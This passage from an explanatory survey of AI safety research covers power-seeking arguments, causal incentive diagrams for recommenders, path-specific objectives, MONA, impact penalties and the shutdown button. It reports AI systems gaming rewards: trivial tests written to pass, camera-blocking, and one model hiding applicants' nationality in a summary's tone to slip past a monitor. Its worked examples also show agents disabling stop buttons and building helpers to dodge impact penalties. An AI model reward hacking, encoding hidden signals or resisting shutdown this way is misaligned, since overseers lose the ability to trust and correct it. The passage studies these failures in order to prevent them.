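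The result still concerns the whole range of possible settings, but a developer picks only one. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) come closer to answering Thorstad in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, where they ask which goals are consistent with an agent's training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so getting the coin and reaching the end were both goals consistent with that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

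Krakovna and Kramar then consider a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose that by carrying on it could reach n states that it can visit repeatedly. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, shutdown must have a higher reward than any of those states. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of the n states gives a different goal, under which carrying on is better. All of these goals fit the training equally well, because training never included these states. So for each goal that favours shutdown, at least n others favour avoiding it, and the share that avoid it is at least n/(n + 1). With three such states, this is 3/4, as in the simple counting argument.

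The proof assumes that:

- the agent learns a goal, and training picks it at random from all those that fit;
- the numbers of states and actions are finite, and rewards are never negative;
- the agent gives enough weight to the future;
- it can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

Thorstad disagrees mainly with the random choice of goal, and expects a capable system trained on a broad range of situations to learn much better than that. CoinRun partly supports both sides. The agent's goal wasn't random, since running to the end is natural to learn from those levels, but it also wasn't the goal the developers wanted.

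Training might even strengthen the wrong goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system with misaligned goals that behaves well during training because it expects supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. Its good behaviour earns high rewards, which reinforce the misaligned goals behind it. After deployment, the system seeks power more openly. This explains how misaligned goals could survive training, but only if the system already has them and can predict its supervisors' reactions.

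Thorstad thinks that language models are less likely to have such narrow goals. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect people with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understood what a person giving it that goal would want, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do, for the same reason that Thorstad separates finding power useful from pursuing it. A model gives up nothing by refusing in a hypothetical, so watching agents that have real tasks and tools is more informative.

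Trained systems also differ from ideal ones in what they can do with new options. Turner and colleagues point out that their main definition gives an ordinary person the power to win the lottery, because some policy would pick the winning ticket. So they offer a second definition that counts only what an agent can achieve with the best policy it knows. On this definition, an agent that can't work the dispatch software gains no power from access to the system, but it does gain power by learning to use it.

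An agent trained to deliver parcels on time can find access useful without having a strange goal or perfect foresight. The critics' arguments still give the shipping company a reason not to infer from the first request for access that the agent wants control of everything. The company can decide which access to grant, make unauthorized access harder to get, or change the agent's objective to penalize gaining power. If it adds a penalty of 10 to the original deduction of 5, the agent still does better with access, at 80 compared with 70 without it. The penalty has to exceed 20 before the agent does better without access.

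## Recommender systems and the preferences of their users

The shipping company could discourage its agent from seeking access by penalizing access. It is harder to decide how large the penalty should be for changing someone's political opinions. A recommender system chooses which posts a social media user sees. Suppose its developers score it on clicks. It can earn clicks by predicting what the user already likes and showing her that, or by changing what she likes so that she clicks more often. The developers want it to earn clicks without trying to change her opinions.

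Suppose the user is a political moderate who opens the app today and again tomorrow. Today the system can show her a calm article about a new tax or an angry one. She would click on the calm article with probability 0.5 and on the angry one with probability 0.4. The calm article leaves her opinions alone, while the angry one has a 50% chance of turning her into an angry partisan. Tomorrow the system will show her whatever suits her opinions by then, and she will click with probability 0.5 if she is still a moderate and 0.9 if she is a partisan. The expected clicks over the two days are:

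- Calm article: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0
- Angry article: 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 1.1

The angry article suits her less well today, but it scores higher because of what it does to her.

### Drawing the incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses cases like this with a *causal influence diagram*, in which one node is the agent's decision, another is its score, and the rest are features of the world. An arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Every other arrow shows a direct causal influence, and the arrows never form a loop.

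For the two articles, we need four nodes: today's opinions, the choice of article, tomorrow's opinions and clicks. The arrows are:

- from today's opinions to the choice of article, because the system has an estimate of what she thinks;
- from today's opinions to tomorrow's opinions, and to clicks;
- from the choice of article to tomorrow's opinions, and to clicks;
- from tomorrow's opinions to clicks.

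A system has a *control incentive* over a variable if influencing that variable is a way to raise its score. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a diagram with a single decision, such an incentive can exist only if arrows lead from the decision, through the variable, to the score. Tomorrow's opinions meet this condition, but today's don't, because no arrow leads to them from the choice of article. The system can only predict today's opinions, even though they affect clicks. Suppose the angry article also keeps the user awake, but her sleep has no effect on her clicks. The system then influences her sleep but has no control incentive over it, because doing so doesn't raise its score.

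Under the formal definition, we check whether the expected score of the agent's best policy would change if one variable took the value it would have had under a different decision. Here the best policy is to show the angry article, which gets 1.1 expected clicks. If we keep the angry article but give the user the opinions she would have had after the calm one, expected clicks fall to 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The system therefore gains 0.2 clicks from the angry article's effect on her opinions.

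A control incentive is possible only if there is a path, and the diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive would be. If the angry article had only a 10% chance of making her a partisan, it would bring 0.94 clicks and the system would show the calm one instead, although the arrows would be the same.

### Delicate state

Adding a penalty for bad opinions to the score would require someone to specify which opinions are bad. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead proposes removing any incentive to influence opinions. The paper calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is both *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm.

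A variable can be subtle because its values have no right ranking, as with political views, or because they have one that we don't trust designers to write down. It can also be subtle for legal reasons, as when the law forbids a trading program to aim at a particular market price, or because of how people have divided up their roles. Judges, for example, apply the law as it stands and leave its political consequences to others.

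Other parts of the same system may be easy to reward. For example, a company may know exactly what it pays for the bandwidth its videos use, so it can subtract that cost from the score.

### Scoring a post as if it had changed nobody's mind

A *path-specific objective* counts the effects of a decision along some paths in the diagram and leaves out the others. To apply one to the two articles, we proceed as follows:

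1. Choose the delicate variable, which here is tomorrow's opinions.
2. Choose a default action, such as showing a weather report, and a rule for what the system will do later.
3. Predict what the user's opinions would be tomorrow if the system took the default action. After a weather report, she is still a moderate.
4. Calculate each article's expected clicks using those opinions, while letting everything else respond to the article.
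5. Show the article with the highest result.

If a is the article, ā the default action and Z(a) the opinions that follow from a, the ordinary objective and the path-specific one are:

- Ordinary: E[ clicks(a, Z(a)) ]
- Path-specific: E[ clicks(a, Z(ā)) ]

| | Today's clicks | Tomorrow's, with her real opinions | Tomorrow's, with default opinions | Ordinary total | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
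| Calm article | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Angry article | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The system now shows the calm article. It may still predict that the angry one would make the user easier to please, but that prediction no longer affects the total.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default opinions. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a policy that the designers trust. If they can't do that, they can use a rule for how opinions usually drift, or freeze opinions at their current values. Everitt and colleagues earlier proposed a version of the last method, which rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Whichever method designers use, the estimate must not depend on the action the system is considering, or the system could again gain reward by changing users' opinions.

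A path-specific agent still responds to changes in the delicate variable. In a small test, Farquhar and colleagues had an agent fetch an ice cream before it melted. The long way earned a reward of 1 and the short way earned 10, but a person was standing on the short way, and the agent could push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushed the person in and took the short way. A path-specific agent, which calculated its rewards as if the person stayed on the path, took the long way. When the researchers made the path-specific agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident, and then it took the short way.

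This is how an agent should treat an off-limits factor if it must take that factor as given. But the objective gives the agent no reason to repair an accident either. The agent would have gained nothing by pulling the person out of the river, even if it could have.

### Influence without an incentive

A recommender system can still change a user's preferences after its incentive to do so is removed. Suppose the user, while still a moderate, clicks on angry articles with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. The path-specific total for the angry article is then 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, compared with 1.0 for the calm one. The system shows the angry article to get today's click, and the user still has a 50% chance of becoming a partisan.

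Path-specific objectives are therefore safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut through any amount of fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people are already exposed to influences that pull in many directions. But they know of no way to prove that a variable is stable, and the preferences in their own experiment were not stable.

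That experiment used the recommender simulation of Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more loyal, meaning they visited more often, and all users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Like the original study, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. But in the path-specific versions, they chose which networks to copy using scores calculated as if the networks had not affected users' preferences.

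Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. They reduced accuracy only a little and added less than 15% to training time. Even recommending articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate system caused more because it kept showing people the same topics.

If the drift itself is the problem, designers could instead penalize any departure from how opinions would have developed otherwise. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, points out that this penalty creates a new control incentive. The user's opinions now affect the score through the penalty, so the system gains by keeping them from changing. That may be what we want if outside propagandists are radicalizing users, but it is worse if a user is discovering new interests.

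### Approval in place of later rewards

A path-specific objective protects only the variables that the designer has named. *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") removes the incentive to influence anything beyond the current step, including variables the designer has not thought of. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, in which a system takes an early action that sets up a later reward and so earns a high score in a way its designers would not want.

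Where ordinary reinforcement learning counts an action's later rewards, MONA uses an overseer's opinion:

- Ordinary: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future, which the overseer must make without seeing the outcome. For the recommender, an editor might rate the calm article's later value at 0.5 and the angry one's at 0.2. The totals are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the system learns to show the calm article. The calculation leaves out the 0.7 clicks that the angry article would actually bring tomorrow.

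If the editor instead waited a day and set her approval equal to the number of clicks, the ratings would be 0.5 and 0.7. The totals would be 1.0 and 1.1, the same as under the ordinary objective.

Farquhar and colleagues used the path test to find which control incentives remain under MONA. An ordinary agent may have an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while a MONA agent may have one to influence only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. So a recommender trained with MONA gains nothing from making the user a partisan by tomorrow. It could still gain from showing her a headline that enrages her within seconds, if rage makes her click now, or from misleading the editor about what an article will do.

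### How MONA performed

The researchers tested MONA on three tasks, comparing it with ordinary training that used the same rewards.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It received high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA led to lower rewards and better results on those tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

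In the second task, the same model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality.

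The ordinary model had learned to hide an applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary praised her low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary warned that she had very little money to spare. Changing applicants' nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but made no difference to the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

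The third task was a simple grid world called Camera Dropbox, where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports how often this happened in the original researchers' released data. Agents with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice 91.5% of the time, and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. For MONA agents, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

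These agents received perfect approval, calculated from a policy that already behaved well. Heath replaced it with approval from a program trained on examples. The best such agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate mainly to training for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. This result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task may also be too unskilled to cheat.

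The source of the approval also mattered in the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the outcome after a frozen copy of the model finished the job. The model in training soon learned to signal the nationality to the frozen copy through its tone, and the hack returned. A prediction market could fail similarly, because traders who foresaw that a hack would succeed would bid up its price without saying why.

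### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent can learn a long plan only if the overseer understands why each step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which baffled expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can match the best possible policy if the approval is ideal, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval is based on that expert's expected results. But in general it earns less reward than ordinary training, so they advised against using it for the systems of 2025, where developers could still catch most reward hacking by monitoring.

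MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could have written code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. A chatbot can flatter its user in a single reply. Developers can make each step small enough for an overseer to judge, but the agent can then do less of its own planning.

### What the designer has to know and decide

Path-specific objectives replace the problem of writing a good reward with several others. The designer has to build a causal model by deciding what the variables are and which ones affect which. Opinions are also hard to observe. Even with a correct diagram, it may be impossible to measure the right quantity by experiment, because we would have to show the user the angry article and then count the clicks of the person she would have been had she seen the weather report. Simulations or extra assumptions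 can provide an answer. Carey cites work by Carroll and colleagues that infers hidden preferences from gradual changes in what people click on.

Two people can also draw different diagrams of the same program. Carey considers a common kind of learning system that estimates the total future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram uses the real future reward as the score, the path to the score runs through the user's opinions and the system has a control incentive. If it uses the estimate, the opinions are a side effect and the incentive disappears, although the program shows the same posts. A diagram without the path is therefore reassuring only if its score is the quantity that training improved.

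The designer must also choose what to protect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, on the grounds that a company may fairly win loyalty through good service. In their simulation, loyalty changed about as much with the path-specific objectives as without them. A critic who regards compulsive use of an app as a harm would want to protect loyalty too. The system also keeps its incentive to influence anything the designer forgot to protect, such as the user's mood.

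Finally, someone has to decide what counts as the natural course of a person's opinions. Suppose the system is choosing a series to show a moderate user next month. Moderates would click on a political series with probability 0.3 and partisans with probability 0.8, while both would click on a gardening series with probability 0.5. If the default is a month of weather reports, the user stays moderate and the system picks gardening. If the default is the platform's existing feed, which would give her a 60% chance of becoming a partisan, the probability that she clicks on the political series is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the system picks politics. The system has no incentive to change her mind in either case, but in the second it caters to a change that the existing feed would have caused.

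## Attainable utility preservation: penalising changes in what an agent could do

Nobody can name everything an agent should leave alone, which limits what path-specific objectives can protect. A factory owner who wants a robot to assemble widgets also wants it not to spill paint, break the conveyor belt or injure anyone, among other things. She can avoid listing all of these by using an *impact penalty*, which reduces the robot's reward according to how much the robot changes, regardless of what it changes.

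She then needs a measure of change. Most physical changes don't matter, so Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured changes in what the agent could go on to do. Their method is *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). The designer gives the agent a task and also picks some auxiliary goals, which the agent never has to pursue. The score of an action a is

Score(a) = R(a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(∅).

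R(a) is the task reward and ∅ stands for doing nothing. Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Dividing the penalty by the sum of Qᵢ(∅) keeps it comparable across situations, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose a robot has to replace a lamp in a locked office. It can ask the caretaker to open the door, or it can take the master key from his desk, which is faster. Its auxiliary goals are watering the building's plants, collecting the waste paper and stacking the spare chairs. If it did nothing, it could score 10 on each. Waiting for the caretaker would leave it a little less time to collect the waste paper. Taking the master key would help with all three goals.

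| | Auxiliary values | Scaled penalty | Task reward | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the caretaker | 10, 9, 10 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Take the master key | 18, 17, 16 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 0.60 | 1.23 |

Taking the key changes the auxiliary values by 8 + 7 + 6 = 21, or 0.7 after dividing by 30. The robot takes the key at a weight of 0.1 and asks the caretaker at a weight of 1. Its choice switches at a weight of 0.45. At weights above 30, the robot leaves the lamp alone.

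Nobody told the robot that the key was off limits. Taking it incurs a large penalty because the key would help with almost any goal, which is also why agents with many different goals would want it.

The auxiliary goals can even be random, if actions that affect an agent's ability to pursue one goal tend to affect its ability to pursue others. Someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, and breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases. An agent that stays able to pursue random goals will then usually stay able to pursue the goal its designers should have given it, so they can still correct the goal they gave it.

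### What the baseline attributes to the agent

The *baseline* is the state of affairs with which we compare an action's results. Whatever happens in both cases cancels out, and the rest counts as the agent's doing, so the designer's choice of baseline determines what is attributed to the agent and what is treated as something that would have happened anyway. The baseline doesn't have to be good. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) explains that doing nothing can turn out badly, but the agent doesn't cause those bad outcomes, so they aren't side effects of its actions.

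The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. An agent with this baseline is held responsible for every change, even those it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent has to walk to a goal square, which it can reach just as fast without touching the dish. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so agents with a starting-state baseline and a penalty for lost or changed abilities took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

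We could instead compare the world with a baseline in which the agent never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent now has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to take a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. It therefore takes the vase off, collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. Researchers call this *offsetting*.

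AUP normally uses a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. AUP penalises the agent once for rescuing the vase. After that, the baseline includes the intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

A stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step and discounted by a factor of 0.996 for each later step. Staying on forever is then worth 250. People will switch the agent off in two steps unless it disables the switch. If it disables the switch now, its auxiliary value is 250. If it does nothing now, it could still disable the switch on the next step, so the value is 249. The penalty for escaping shutdown is therefore based on a change of 1 instead of 250.

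The remedy is to look further ahead with *rollouts*. We compare acting once and then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing throughout. The agent is still on at the end of one rollout and off at the end of the other, so the penalty is large.

Doing nothing is also sometimes a bad baseline. If an agent is driving on a winding road, letting go of the wheel leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would also spill in the crash.

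Offsetting can also be desirable. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so it has no reason to close it. We want the agent to undo changes that were only a means to its task, such as the open door, but not changes that were the point of the task, such as the rescued vase. Lindner and colleagues conclude that none of the proposed baselines makes this distinction.

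### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' own penalty, *relative reachability*, uses states of the world in place of auxiliary goals. It asks how much harder the agent has made it to reach each state:

d = average over all states x of max(R(baseline; x) − R(now; x), 0).

R(y; x) measures how easily the agent can get from state y to state x. It ranges from 0 if the agent can't get there to 1 if it is already there. An earlier approach based the penalty only on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Any irreversible action received the maximum penalty, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases was no larger than for breaking one. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred, because that puts more states out of reach.

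The "max" in the formula means that only losses count, whereas AUP also counts gains. If we counted only losses in the master-key example, the penalty for asking the caretaker would still be 0.03, but the penalty for taking the key would be zero, so the robot would take the key whatever weight we gave the penalty.

*Towards a New Impact Measure*, which introduced AUP, explains why the penalty counts both losses and gains in what an agent could attain, compared with doing nothing. An action can cause a loss by using up opportunities. Power-seeking increases what the agent could attain, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't restrain it. However, counting both means the agent is also penalised for improvements, and Krakovna and colleagues note that this can get in the way of desirable changes.

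### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested these choices in five small grid worlds. The side effects to avoid were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The AUP agents had 30 random auxiliary goals.

| | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
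|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise, no rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

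Most of the failures are expected from the arguments above. The relative reachability agent used the never-acted baseline and counted only losses, so the table doesn't show that auxiliary goals are better than reachability. Turner and colleagues expect that the agent would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and were penalised for gains too.

In the crate world, five random auxiliary goals were enough, but the weight on the penalty mattered more. Reaching the goal square ended the game, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero and made the scaled penalty exactly 1. The task reward was also 1, so with a weight above 1 the penalty outweighed the reward and the agent never finished.

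These worlds had a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test and judged that AUP and relative reachability needed more research before anyone could use them in such large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent earns points by building or removing certain patterns. In the process it can destroy patterns of green cells, which don't affect its score. SafeLife measures side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without the agent.

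In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a network on 100,000 frames of random play to compress each frame into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
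|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The penalty worked less well in a separate set of runs on the first task, where the penalised agent caused just over half the side effects of the agent without a penalty. Surprisingly, such an arbitrary goal still helped. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so a penalty based on almost any one of them will reflect the damage.

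A penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state prevented more side effects than AUP on two of the tasks, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing, as one might expect when the penalty compares a world that changes by itself with its starting state.

AUP performed worse with more than two auxiliary goals, the reverse of what happened in the grid worlds, perhaps because the agent learned poor estimates of its prospects. The agent also stopped moving when the researchers raised the penalty's weight far enough.

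### Adjusting the weight as the agent acts

A designer who has to choose the weight in advance can easily get it wrong. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's sum of absolute differences but adjust the weight after every step. The designer sets a target α for the average loss, where a loss of 1 is a violation and 0 is a clean step. If ℓ is the latest loss and η the step size, the rule is

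new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α).

With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, each violation raises the weight by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore holds steady when one step in ten is a violation.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss can't stay above the target in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss and that a large enough weight always makes the agent choose it. If a weight of 1 is large enough and the agent starts with a weight of 0, the average loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.21 after 100 steps and 0.111 after 1,000.

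They also replaced the auxiliary goals with scores of any kind. They tested this on text adventure games that tempt the player to lie, steal or hurt people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the possible moves, and five copies of a smaller model scored them, each on a different concern, such as harm or honesty. The baseline was the move that Sonnet judged to have the fewest violations. In one game, a 10% target reduced violations from 30.0% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward. In another, a 15% target reduced them from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the reward.

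The penalty now depends on how the scorers rate the move itself, rather than on what the agent could do afterwards. Someone also had to decide that harm and honesty matter, which partly brings back the list that AUP was supposed to make unnecessary. Because the differences are absolute, the penalty also applies to a move that a scorer rates as kinder than the baseline.

Overman and Bayati compared their method, which adjusts the penalty weight, with ordinary AUP at a fixed weight of 0.2. They used a grid world where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and the agent harms any animals in a square it enters. Over 70 steps in summer, the agent with the adjustable weight did less harm (61 against 88). In winter it did more (55 against 19) but visited 36 squares instead of 19. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, but the adjustable weight did more harm in total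 across these two runs (116 against 107). An agent with a target rate takes more risks whenever it has been safe for a while. As they acknowledge, this makes the method less suitable for rare catastrophes, where one violation is too many.

### What the auxiliary goals leave out

AUP still needs someone to choose the auxiliary goals. Random ones worked in small worlds, but the robot in the office building could shred an employee's only copy of a contract without much changing what it could do with the plants, the waste paper or the chairs. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) identifies the underlying problem that AUP protects the agent's own options, not those of the people its actions affect. An action that reduces people's options often reduces the agent's too, as breaking a lift would, but not always.

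Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest reusing goals from earlier training. If an agent has already learned to handle vases, clean floors and make widgets, it can estimate how any action would affect those goals, and it will be penalised for breaking vases without a separate rule against it. This is less work for the designer than listing every possible accident, but it doesn't help with anything the earlier tasks didn't involve.

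### Small steps and helpers

A stepwise baseline also reduces the total penalty for gaining power gradually. Suppose the robot copies ordinary keys, one at a time, and each copy raises its total auxiliary value by 1. After 21 copies, the total has gone from 30 to 51, as it would with the master key. The penalties run from 1/30, 1/31 and so on down to 1/50, and add up to 0.54 instead of 0.7. If each key also lets the robot finish a small job worth 0.05, every copy is worth making at a weight of 1. With the never-acted baseline, the robot would still face the full penalty of 0.7, but it would also regain the incentive to put vases back on conveyor belts.

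A capable agent might avoid the penalty altogether by building a helper. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gives an example in which an agent has to get a robot, either itself or another, onto a blue button, and its penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red one. The agent starts eight steps from the red button. The short route to the blue button takes nine steps but passes close to the red one, so the agent would be penalised for becoming able to reach it sooner. The safe route takes 28 steps. If the agent builds a helper and sends it down the short route, the agent itself stays eight steps from the red button, so the helper's journey adds no penalty. This plan is faster than the safe route if building the helper takes fewer than 19 steps.

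With a stepwise baseline, the agent can program the helper to keep still for two turns and then do whatever serves the task. Switching the helper on doesn't change how quickly the agent could reach the red button. From then on the agent does nothing, which is never penalised. Rollouts can restrict the helper, but the agent may still gain by building it.

In the office building, the robot could give the master key to a helper that won't take its orders, and the robot's own auxiliary values would stay at 10, 10 and 10. More generally, any agent that can restrict its own future actions can evade a penalty on what it could do. Relative reachability is harder to evade this way, because a helper that ignores the agent's orders can't make up for options the agent has lost. But relative reachability does little to stop an agent from gaining power.

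One commenter on the post argues that a robust measure would have to include specific facts about the environment, just as our rules about responsibility for a child's actions do. Another replies that simple measures already work in complex environments. SafeLife supports that reply for ordinary accidents, but its agents couldn't design helpers. The loophole matters most for agents much more capable than those in any of these experiments.

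### Tasks that need large effects

Some useful tasks require big changes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They reply that a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, but not a ban. The designer can start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. In the master-key example, the designer would see the robot do nothing until the weight fell below 30, then ask the caretaker, and she could stop there. But if the key were the only way into the office, the robot would do nothing until the weight fell below 1.86, and then it would take the key.

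Lindner and colleagues add that in a chaotic world even small actions have large effects. A walk across the room may eventually alter the weather. An agent that predicts well enough to foresee this will be penalised for everything it does, so it may do nothing. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight enough for the agent to act, the penalty may no longer prevent real damage. Describing the world more coarsely helps, but some harmless changes will still show up in the description.

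AUP also doesn't account for permission. If the caretaker gives the robot the master key and tells the robot to use it, the auxiliary values still rise to 18, 17 and 16, and the penalty is still 0.7. For software agents, designers can handle permission more directly. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels each tool by whether it only calculates, reads data, makes a change that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible, because the recipients will have read it. The agent must propose any irreversible step and wait for the user to confirm it. Once the user confirms, the agent may go ahead, however large the effect.

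This again requires a list, but a list of tools is much shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small language models to follow these rules. The models learned to ask before using the irreversible tools they had practised with, but this behaviour only partly carried over to new ones.

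## The shutdown button

In the grid worlds, the AUP agent left its off-switch alone only because disabling it brought a large penalty. Other researchers have tried to design agents that have nothing to gain by disabling the switch.

Suppose a robot is counting the stock in a warehouse overnight. A finished count is worth 10 and a partial one 2. The manager has a stop button, which she will press with probability 0.5. The robot can disable the button, but this takes time and lowers the payoff by 1.

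- Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6
- Disable it: 10 − 1 = 9

A robot that maximises expected value disables the button. The manager needs it to treat the button as off-limits.

### What the button requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, although rational agents normally have an incentive to resist. They study the stop button as a small model of correction in general, and list five requirements for the agent's utility function:

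1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives no incentive to cause one.
4. It gives an incentive to build helpers and successors only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal task.

The obvious approach is to reward the robot for stopping. If the reward is c, leaving the button alone is worth 5 + 0.5c. Disabling the button is still worth 9, so the robot disables it if c is below 8. If the robot can also press the button itself, with a penalty of 1, it does so when c is above 12. A robot that couldn't reach the button might misbehave until the manager pressed it.

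Any shutdown reward between 8 and 12 works here, but the range narrows as the robot loses less by interfering. If it loses only 0.1 by disabling or pressing the button, the reward must be between 9.8 and 10.2. And if the robot later finds a way to make a finished count worth 15, a fixed reward of 10 is no longer enough to keep it from disabling the button.

### Utility indifference

*Utility indifference*, a method from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the payment to the robot's circumstances. Let U_N be the score for the normal task and U_S the score for shutting down properly. If the manager doesn't press the button, the robot gets U_N. If she does, it gets U_S plus a compensation that depends on its earlier action a:

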